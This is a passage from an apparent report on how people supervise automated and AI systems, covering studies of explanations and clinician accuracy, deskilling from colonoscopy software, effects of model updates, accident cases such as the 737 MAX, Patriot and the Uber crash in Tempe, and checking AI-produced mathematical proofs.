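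Engineers often respond to such failures by collecting more examples. Cummings doubts that this can continue indefinitely, because each new sensor and set of conditions requires more data. If ten conditions, such as weather, lighting and road surface, can each take five values, there are almost 9.8 million combinations to test. Testing all of them would still miss any condition the testers had not thought of, and few would have thought of stickers.

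Cummings attributes brittleness to a lack of top-down reasoning, which uses expectations and context to fill in missing information. Her examples are several years old, and newer systems may handle many of them. Researchers have also found intermediate steps in language models, which makes it harder to argue that all machine learning only detects patterns. But although a better model may fail less often, testers still don't know in advance where it will fail.

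A readable model reduces this problem but does not remove it. The five-term score distinguishes at most 18 kinds of person, so a judge could list its output for every one. She would then know exactly how it behaves, but not whether its risk estimates would still be right in another state or after a change in policing. She would need new data for that, as she would with a neural network.

### What people can know about three kinds of model

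The table applies the four kinds of knowledge from the sepsis example to the five-term score, a neural network that classifies medical images, and a large language model.

| | Small risk score | Image classifier | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | An expert can know relevant facts that the score omits | An expert can read the same images and compare results | An expert can judge answers in her own field, but the model covers many |
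| Calculation | Anyone can follow all of it | Developers can list every number but can interpret only part of what the numbers represent | Developers can trace some steps in some answers |
| Behaviour | Anyone can work out the output for every case | Testers can estimate it for images like those tested | Testers can sample it, but small changes in wording may alter the answer |
| Limits | Testing can establish them for the groups tested | Testing can find weak conditions but may miss unusual ones | Testing covers only a small part of the possible uses |

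The workings version of the standard is therefore realistic for the risk score, but nobody can currently meet it in full for a large language model, including the people who built the model. The limits version requires evidence from testing in all three cases, and that evidence becomes less complete as the range of possible inputs grows.

An operator usually knows even less than the table suggests. A developer can inspect a language model's activations and change them to see what happens, while a doctor who uses the same model through a hospital's software may see only the answer.

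## How operators gain and lose understanding

An operator who sees only a model's answers depends on other people for most of what she knows about it. Her hospital can show her the model's calculation or reasoning with each output, or teach her about the model before she starts using it. Some of these methods have made people worse at catching errors. She can also lose understanding over time, because her skills may fade when a machine does the work and her knowledge may go out of date when developers change the model.

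### Showing the whole calculation

If a model is simple enough to read, the operator can see all of it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 members of the public, that tested whether this helps. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model that calculated a weighted sum of either two facts about each flat, its floor area and number of bathrooms, or eight. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same flats and the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

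For each flat, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed good predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box, although following them more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate.

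The last two flats in the test had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see the model's weights had a complete and accurate account of the calculation, as the workings version of the standard requires, but they corrected these prices less than people who could not see the weights.

The researchers suspected that seeing the model's weights kept people from noticing what was odd about the flat, and their later experiments support this. When participants estimated the price before they saw the model, those who could see the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the screen displayed a warning that a flat was unusual, the gap between people who could and could not see the weights almost disappeared. Such a warning works only if somebody knows beforehand which cases are unusual. The participants were also not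 property experts, and an estate agent might have noticed the extra bathroom without a warning.

### Explaining each output

Explanations designed for experts have had mixed results. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5 per cent accurate on their own and 87.7 per cent accurate when they saw an AI system's prediction. Adding a saliency map raised their accuracy to 88.5 per cent, a gain that could be due to chance.

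A language model can explain itself in sentences, which a doctor may find easier to judge than a coloured map. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations on 101 American radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or as step-by-step reasoning that ended in one diagnosis.

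The gain in the table is the difference in accuracy compared with radiologists who worked alone. The ranges show how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, which varied with whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. For the list, the figures refer to the top diagnosis.

| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's accuracy | Gain in points | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
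|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only, or nearly so | 75% | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was too large to attribute to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the diagnosis alone, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often in those two cases. The reasoning seems to have helped in other ways. GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it wrote out its steps, and radiologists rejected fewer of its correct diagnoses. They accepted correct diagnoses as readily when the reasoning contained mistakes (94 per cent) as when it was sound (91 per cent), which suggests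 that they were not checking it closely.

The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. It was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the patients for whom GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. But the reported percentages suggest that there were just eight such patients, and radiologists diagnosed them so accurately that GPT-4 was probably right about nearly all of them. The second analysis is therefore weak evidence about how well radiologists catch errors.

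The list of five diagnoses made radiologists much more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Its top diagnosis was wrong for seven patients, although for three of them the right one appeared further down. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options discourages doctors from thinking of others. Part of the difference may also be because the groups judged different sets of mistakes, since GPT-4 made only four errors with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, with or without its help.

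In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), Yu, Chen and colleagues separated the effect of a model's answer from the effect of its reasoning. They asked 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital to diagnose five patients each. For every patient, the doctor gave a diagnosis, saw the ten diagnoses that a language model ranked most likely, and answered again. The doctor then saw the model's reasoning and gave a final answer.

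Doctors' scores rose after they saw the list, mainly among those who did not specialise in blood diseases, but the reasoning did not raise them significantly further. When the list lacked the right diagnosis, the odds that a doctor failed to improve were 46 times as high after the list and 54 times as high after the reasoning. The confidence intervals run from about 6 to nearly 7,000, so the size of the effect is unknown. The trial shows that the model's reasoning did not make up for a missing diagnosis, but it can't show how often the reasoning persuaded doctors of a wrong one, because it counts doctors who were misled together with those who were merely not helped.

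Explanations can expose errors. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, members of the public interpreted radiology reports. On tasks where both they and the AI had been wrong, their judgements shifted towards the right answer after they saw the explanation for the AI's prediction. Explanations also improved accuracy in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, but that result is less informative about supervision because the researchers gave participants only correct advice, so it contained no errors to catch.

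### Teaching people a learned rule

A developer can also teach operators a model's rule before they start work. If the operators then perform better than people who studied only examples, the model reaches Michie's ultra-strong grade. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) measured this difference in accuracy, which would be negative if the lesson did harm.

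The researchers used a board game with nine territories on three islands. Players take turns to claim territories, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The game has the same structure as noughts and crosses, but is disguised so that few participants would recognise a strategy they already knew. A program had learned how to win from positions where victory was one, two or three moves away. Its rule for winning in two moves was to create two separate threats to win while leaving the opponent none. The three-move rule included the two-move rule and also depended on what would happen after the opponent's reply.

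All participants practised on example positions and saw the correct moves. Half also received explanations based on the program's rules, in words and pictures. Among 58 people recruited online whose initial skill was close to average, the explanations improved play in two-move positions, worsened it in three-move positions, and had no clear effect when a player could win immediately.

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window", a later version of Michie's human window that sets two conditions. The rule must be small enough to learn, and applying it must take less mental effort than solving the problem without it. They measure size by the number of possible rules among which a learner would have to search:

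B = mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ,

where m is the number of patterns a clause can follow, p the number of basic concepts, j the most conditions a clause can contain, and n the number of clauses. In the game, m is 4 and both p and j are 2. Four clauses give about one million possible rules, while seven give about 34 billion.

A group of university students could describe strategies of about four clauses, and the online participants about two. The full three-move rule has seven clauses, so people probably learned only part of it, and that part led them to worse moves than their own judgement would have. The one-move rule was short enough to learn, but it saved no effort because a player can look for the winning move directly.

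The evidence for this account is limited. The researchers estimated people's limits from what participants wrote in the same experiment, so they still need to test those limits on new rules and new people. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect. But the program's rules were correct, so the harm cannot have come from bad advice. A hospital that teaches a long rule in a short course should therefore check whether staff perform better with it than before.

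Writing good lessons takes an expert's time. In a 2025 trial, Muggleton and colleagues had language models turn learned programs into plain explanations. The task was to choose the test that would best locate a single fault in a circuit. The best test splits the possible faults as evenly as possible, because the information it yields is the entropy of the split. With eight possible faults, a test that separates four from four yields 1 bit, while one that separates one from seven yields 0.54 bits.

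Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned only from practice with feedback, 62 also read explanations written by language models, and 42 read short explanations by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits or on two related problems. In a later analysis of people who had started well, those with expert explanations did better on circuits than the other groups. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs to be tested in a separate trial. Language models acting as judges had rated the machine-written explanations above the handwritten templates of earlier studies, but their ratings did not predict whether people would learn.

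These lessons aimed to make people better at a task, as the task version of the standard requires. Neither trial asked participants to catch a machine's errors after the lesson.

### Training on the tool's failures

General courses on AI teach doctors that models can be wrong, but not necessarily where a particular tool goes wrong. The ChatGPT-4o trial could not show whether its 20-hour course helped, because every doctor had taken it. A trial that compared trained and untrained doctors would have to include correct advice as well as advice with planted errors, because a course that taught doctors to reject all advice would also protect them from the errors.

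More specific training would show operators the tool's own failures. Suppose the sepsis alarm misses sepsis in one patient in 200 because beta blockers slow the pulse. A nurse who sees ten patients a night would meet such a patient about once every 20 nights, and she would learn from the case only if somebody later told her the patient had sepsis. A trainer could show her ten of these cases in an afternoon, along with ten patients on the same drugs for whom the alarm was right. She would then have to learn what distinguishes the two groups, not just that the alarm can fail.

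If the training leaves out cases where the system was right, it may only make the operator more suspicious. She would flag more outputs without getting better at telling right ones from wrong ones. She would catch more errors, but could also overrule enough correct outputs to raise the combined error rate of operator and system. A hospital that counted only the errors she caught would conclude that the training had worked, even if the combined error rate had risen.

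Training on failures also covers only those that somebody has already found, so it teaches operators the tool's limits only as far as testing has revealed them.

### Losing skill through disuse

An operator who learned her job before the machine arrived may lose some of her ability once it does part of the work. Bainbridge warned of this in 1983, and colonoscopy has since provided a test. In a colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) moves a camera through the bowel to look for growths, and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Sánchez cites a randomised trial with 685 patients in which the software raised this share from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

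A Polish study published in 2025 compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 endoscopists performed without such AI software, some before their clinics introduced it and some after. According to Sánchez, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations before and 22.4 per cent afterwards. If lost skill caused the whole drop, they were missing adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found them.

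The study does not establish that. It compared two periods and had no control group of similar doctors who never used AI, so a change in the patients, the workload or the choice of which patients to examine without AI could also have lowered the rate.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This measure needs no laboratory result but depends on the doctor's estimate of size.

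| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After allowing for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in the doctors' polyp detection rates from before they had the software to after. Six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often at the end than at the start, five more often, and two about as often.

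Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. Skill might therefore fade during use and return afterwards. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The trial could also have missed a real decline, because the confidence interval for the experienced group is compatible with a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one.

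Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after the software was introduced. Ordinary practice could have improved the doctors' skill over those three years and hidden a loss from using the software.

The Polish conditions are closer to normal hospital use, since a hospital that adopts a tool usually keeps it. Even if the loss is real, patients may be better off overall while the software works, because it finds growths that doctors would miss. The danger is greatest when the software fails or is unavailable and staff suddenly have to perform at their old standard without it. A hospital could test for the loss by scheduling some examinations without AI and tracking each doctor's results.

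### When the model changes

An update can suddenly make an operator's knowledge of a tool wrong, even if her own skill is intact. Suppose a nurse has learned that the sepsis alarm is unreliable for heart patients, so she checks all of them herself and trusts the alarm for everyone else. The developer then releases an update that fixes most of the errors in heart patients but introduces a few in other patients.

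| Per 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have heart disease | Old alarm | Updated alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm's errors in heart patients | 30 | 5 |
| Alarm's errors in other patients | 20 | 25 |
| Total errors by the alarm | 50 | 30 |
| Errors the nurse corrects | 27 | 4.5 |
| Right outputs the nurse spoils | 7 | 9.5 |
| Final errors | 30 | 35 |

The alarm makes 40 per cent fewer errors after the update, but the nurse and the alarm together make more errors. Her hit rate has fallen from 60 to 17 per cent, although she is as skilled and careful as before. If the developer announces only that the alarm has become more accurate, she has no reason to change her habits. She would need the new error rates for heart patients and for others, and ideally examples of patients for whom the alarm used to be right and is now wrong.

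Small changes can have this effect too. In the radiology experiment, Spitzer and colleagues changed only the instructions they gave GPT-4. It diagnosed 15 of the 20 patients correctly when asked for a plain answer, 13 when asked for a list, and 16 when asked for step-by-step reasoning. A supplier could change a model's instructions in the same way, and users might not notice.

A language model's answers can also vary when nobody has changed anything. Yu and colleagues gave seven models the same patient records five times each. They scored the overlap between each model's lists of diagnoses from 0, for nothing in common, to 1, for identical lists. ChatGPT-4o averaged 0.15. An operator who remembers that it missed a certain disease last week cannot assume that it will miss the disease again today. The study measured the models' outputs, and a separate test would be needed to measure how much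 this variation affects an experienced operator.

A fixed model can become less reliable if it is used at a hospital with different patients or if the patients change. Sánchez describes an independent test of a sepsis model already in clinical use, which scored an AUC of 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Routine use had not revealed the problem. Individual nurses and doctors see too few patients to notice a gradual change in the model's error rate, so the hospital has to monitor it.

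### Confidence and the hit rate

Operators' opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it helps them catch errors. The radiologists found GPT-4's three formats about equally helpful, yet they followed wrong diagnoses at least twice as often with the list of five as with the other formats. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 118 non-experts who saw several kinds of explanation. They gave the best scores for understanding, trust and satisfaction to those that used counterfactuals, which are images altered so that the AI's answer would change. Greater trust helps when the AI is right, but it makes the AI's errors harder to catch.

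Ratings can also reflect hindsight. The doctors in the blood-disease trial rated the model's information poorly when its list lacked the right diagnosis, but they did so after learning what the patient had. They may not have suspected a problem while they were deciding.

The best evidence of an improved hit rate comes from the flat-pricing experiments, where people caught more of the model's mistakes if they made their own estimate first or were warned that the case was unusual. Both methods direct attention to the case instead of the model. They may work less well with experts on harder tasks, since the teachers who scored videos before seeing the AI's scores still disagreed with fewer than half of the planted errors. Showing people the model's weights made them catch fewer errors, and showing step-by-step reasoning did not help them catch more than a diagnosis alone did. The effect of AI-literacy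 courses on the hit rate is unknown.

A hospital that tests its staff with the tool should test them before and after any course, with new cases after several months of use, and whenever the supplier changes the model.

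## What accidents show about operators who did not know their automation

Trials can measure how often people catch planted errors, but no lives are at stake in them. Accident investigators study real failures and often record what the operators knew, how long they had to act and where they were looking. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX and operators of American missile batteries lacked important knowledge about their systems. Uber had trained a test driver on her system, but she had a television show playing on her phone when it failed.

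### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, an almost new 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Four months later another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157, and authorities grounded the model worldwide.

The MAX has bigger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changes its aerodynamics (The Independent). Boeing therefore added software called MCAS to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors when the nose pointed too high (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air. On the Lion Air flight this sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down.

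Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* reports that Indonesian investigators found nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to a malfunction of MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control system. Neither the flight manual nor the training mentioned MCAS, so the pilots had no reason to suspect it. They had to work out what was wrong while struggling to control the aircraft.

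The 737 MAX pilots needed to know that one bad sensor could make MCAS push the nose down, and how to stop it. They did not need to fly better than MCAS or follow its whole calculation. This is close to the version of the standard that requires operators to know a system's limits. Boeing's engineers had designed MCAS, so the company could have put both facts in the manual.

The pilots' ignorance of MCAS was probably one cause of the first crash, but it cannot have been the only one. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight also had control problems and landed, although their manual did not mention MCAS either. The Phnom Penh Post's *Damning report issued Lion Air crash* describes how maintenance staff then failed to find that the sensor was miscalibrated. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, notes that the investigators listed nine contributing factors. Boeing warned airlines about the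 fault after the first crash, so ignorance probably explains less of the second.

Boeing changed the software as well as the manuals and training. MCAS now turns on only if two sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the control column. These changes protect even a pilot who has never heard of MCAS. Boeing says the software changes alone will prevent the conditions that occurred on the Lion Air flight. If Boeing is right, the pilots' lack of knowledge about MCAS would have mattered much less with a better design.

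### Patriot missiles in Iraq

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot tracks objects by radar, and its computer classifies them. The system fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

On 22 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The criteria for that classification were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent.

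The battery also sent a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could not try a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes for it.

The Army had trained the operators to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but not the threats in Iraq or how to recognise false alarms. They believed a missile was coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

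An operator who knew how broad the criteria were would have had a reason to doubt the classification. But if the object had been a missile, waiting might have killed the battery's own crew. The operators also needed evidence about this particular object, but their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Current information about the airspace may therefore have mattered more than a deeper understanding of Patriot.

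Commanders then kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so they could check again before anything fired. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White (The Register, 2004).

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this happened. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. Radar interference had created a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order caused a launcher to fire. The interceptor searched for the ballistic missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

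The officer either did not know that his order would have this effect or forgot under pressure. He needed to know one fact about the system's behaviour and remember it at that moment. A separate command to fire would have protected him in either case.

Hawley blames much of the problem on training. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used less experienced Patriot crews and trained them less. An Army board later criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley argues that operators often need to understand in depth how a system's control algorithms determine its actions, and that they should learn this by practising on difficult cases. His argument supports the workings version of the standard.

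But Hawley doubts that training is enough. Like Bainbridge, he thinks people are very bad at watching a machine for long periods and then intervening. The general who asked his laboratory to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley says he no longer knows what adequate training for such a job would be.

His account is personal, and he had warned of these problems in a 1992 paper. But there is other evidence that the military knew of some weaknesses beforehand. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), too few aircraft had been positively identified in past exercises. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise", according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.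 SpaceNews reports that the panel also thought the system had too much autonomy and its operators too small a role.

After the second shooting, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask. The Army later added more checks on decisions to fire and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become much longer, and that similar incidents still occurred in tests when operators met situations they had not trained for. The changes to training had not reliably taught operators to recognise the system's errors.

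### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

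| Seconds before impact | What the software did | Where the driver was looking |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian but classified her as a vehicle | Down, towards her phone |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other" and planned to steer around her | Down |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision and began a one-second delay before any braking | Down, until about 1 second before impact |
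| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | At the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control when the driver turned the wheel | At the road |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber also had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

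Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, and it relied on the driver to deal with real emergencies. The software gave her no warning when the delay began. If it still could not avoid a collision when the delay ended, it was designed not to brake hard just to reduce the impact. A driver who waited for the alert would have had a fifth of a second to react.

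The driver had at least three weeks of training, which covered the software's limitations and included practice with dummies that imitated jaywalking pedestrians. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber required drivers to watch the road with their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake. The NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge of the driving system as a factor in the crash.

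The records cannot show what she believed about the risk. While the car was moving, she looked down towards where she had put her phone 34 per cent of the time. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it usually works. Research it cites found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

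More knowledge would probably not have helped the operator unless it had also made her watch the road. She met the task version of the standard in this case, since almost any driver can recognise a woman pushing a bicycle. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start braking in time to prevent the crash.

Inattention lowers the hit rate, as lack of time did for the surgeon who could check only half the diagnoses. If the automation's errors are equally likely at any moment, a driver who looks away 34 per cent of the time misses about a third of the errors she would otherwise catch, however much she knows.

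The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Uber had put two people in each car, but removed one in autumn 2017 after making events simpler to record. Cameras faced the drivers, but Uber seldom checked the recordings. It still caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, so the problem went beyond one driver.

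Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two companies' radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo stood to benefit from this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But a British research centre that re-created the crash with a dummy also found that the car would avoid the collision or slow down considerably.

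When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited the cars to 25 miles an hour and put two people in each. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to the driver's supervisor. Uber left Volvo's braking system on, removed the one-second delay from its own software and made that software store an object's earlier positions. It also expanded driver training, but most of the changes did not depend on drivers understanding the software better.

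### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports can show that an operator lacked knowledge, but not how much difference the knowledge would usually make. Suppose 1,000 crews face the same malfunction, and 900 of them have never heard of the function that failed. If one crew in 50 crashes in each group, 18 of the 20 crashes will involve uninformed crews, even though knowledge made no difference. Boeing had left MCAS out of every pilot's manual, so the Lion Air investigators would have found this gap whether or not it mattered. To measure the effect of knowledge, they would have to compare informed and uninformed crews, including those who recovered.

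Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the Patriot system apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles during the invasion. With the two friendly aircraft, that makes 11 engagements, of which 18 per cent were mistakes. This figure similarly leaves out every occasion when operators doubted the computer and held their fire. Those cases would show whether some operators knew something that the others did not.

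Investigators can also be too ready to blame the person nearest the accident. The Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case because he could have aborted the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, since the crew probably never knew they had fired at an aircraft. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes how the US Navy first blamed the crew of the destroyer USS John McCain for a 2017 collision that killed ten sailors, and how later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. It argues that the way the military buys and develops software contributes to such accidents.

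It is also uncertain how far these cases apply to learned models. Programmers wrote the logic of MCAS and the criteria that Patriot used to classify missiles, so investigators could find the faults and engineers could fix them. The NTSB says that developers of driving systems like Uber's rely on machine learning, but several of the faults it found in Tempe were design choices that Uber could have told its drivers about, such as discarding an object's history and delaying the brakes. If the fault lies in a large neural network's parameters, the developers may not be able to say what the operator should have known, even after the accident.

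Records of ordinary use could fill part of the gap. Uber asked its drivers to mark on a tablet whether each takeover had been critical. Investigators could replay those takeovers in simulation to see which had prevented a crash, and so count the errors drivers caught as well as those they missed.

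## Supervising a system that outperforms its experts

The test driver in Tempe could have recognised the pedestrian herself, so she only needed to watch the road. Supervision is harder when a system does its task better than any available expert. Nobody meets the task version of the standard for such a system, so a hospital that followed it literally would have to reject the most accurate tools for its most dangerous decisions. The alternative is to find people who can recognise the system's errors even when they could not have solved the problem themselves.

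### Checking an answer instead of finding it

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm the answer, 83 × 97, with one multiplication. If a life-critical task had this property, an expert could supervise a system that performs it far better than she does.

Mathematical proofs come closest. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that breaks the argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. The aim, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, is to "remove expertise and persuasion from the picture". In November 2026 the start-up Axiom Math announced that it had translated the classification of finite simple groups, a central result about symmetry, into a form that a computer can verify. The original proof runs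 to tens of thousands of pages, and no human had fully understood it. Axiom says it also found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers.

A mathematician can rely on this check without meeting the task or workings version of the standard, but she has to know which statement the computer verified, and people can get this wrong. In one example from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), a user gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When the user asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors and produced a valid proof, so Lean confirmed the theorem even though the user's argument was wrong.

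Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. One step in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest step in the Lean code needs five and so proves something weaker. They do not claim the paper's proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

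Proof-checking software doesn't remove the need for expertise, but it can make the expert's job much smaller, because the expert can review the theorem instead of the proof, which is usually far longer. Suppose engineers prove that a braking program always stops a train before a red signal. A computer can check every step of the proof, but it takes somebody who knows railways to notice that the theorem assumes dry rails.

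### When the truth appears years later

There is no such check on a prognosis. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised Clairity Breast, a program that uses a screening mammogram to calculate a woman's risk of developing breast cancer within five years. AuntMinnie's *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction* explains that the program analyses the image separately from the radiologist's interpretation. Its maker says it uses patterns that "may not be visible to the human eye", according to Applied Radiology's *FDA Clears First AI Tool to Predict 5-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2025).

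Suppose the program gives a patient a 3 per cent risk of developing cancer within five years. A radiologist could catch a gross mistake, such as a score from another woman's image, but she can't tell if the figure should have been 6 per cent. Waiting five years won't settle it, because a 3 per cent risk is compatible with the patient developing cancer or not. Among 100 women correctly given that score, about three should develop cancer, but six or more will do so by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The radiologist would need records of many more women to check the score, and by the time she had them, the developer may have replaced the program.

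Experts may not be able to check a system's output by examining the evidence more closely. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events*, a review, describes a model that predicts death within a year from an electrocardiogram. Its AUC was 0.88 for all patients and still 0.85 for those whose traces had been interpreted as normal. These results don't prove that the model is better than a doctor who also knows the patient's age and illnesses. But a trace that looks normal to a doctor gives her little basis for checking the model's warning.

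### Whether judging expert work takes expertise

Critics of the argument that checking is easy can reply that recognising an error usually takes the same knowledge as avoiding it. The teachers who accepted a wrong account of DNA copying, for example, did not know enough biology to see the mistake. Omissions are even harder to spot, since a surgeon who has never heard of a rare disease won't notice that it is missing from a list of possible diagnoses.

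Even leading specialists struggle to judge a system's work by reading it. Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians have complained that AI laboratories have flooded their field with almost impenetrable papers. OpenAI has withheld a 1,147-page proof about Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, while a committee of five physicists tries to verify it.

The volume of work also makes supervision harder. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) describes a catalogue that OpenAI published on 6 October, in which about 42 per cent of the main results have a version that a computer can check. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and has revised fourteen others. The average result took computing equivalent to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*,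 but a specialist may need far longer to read one.

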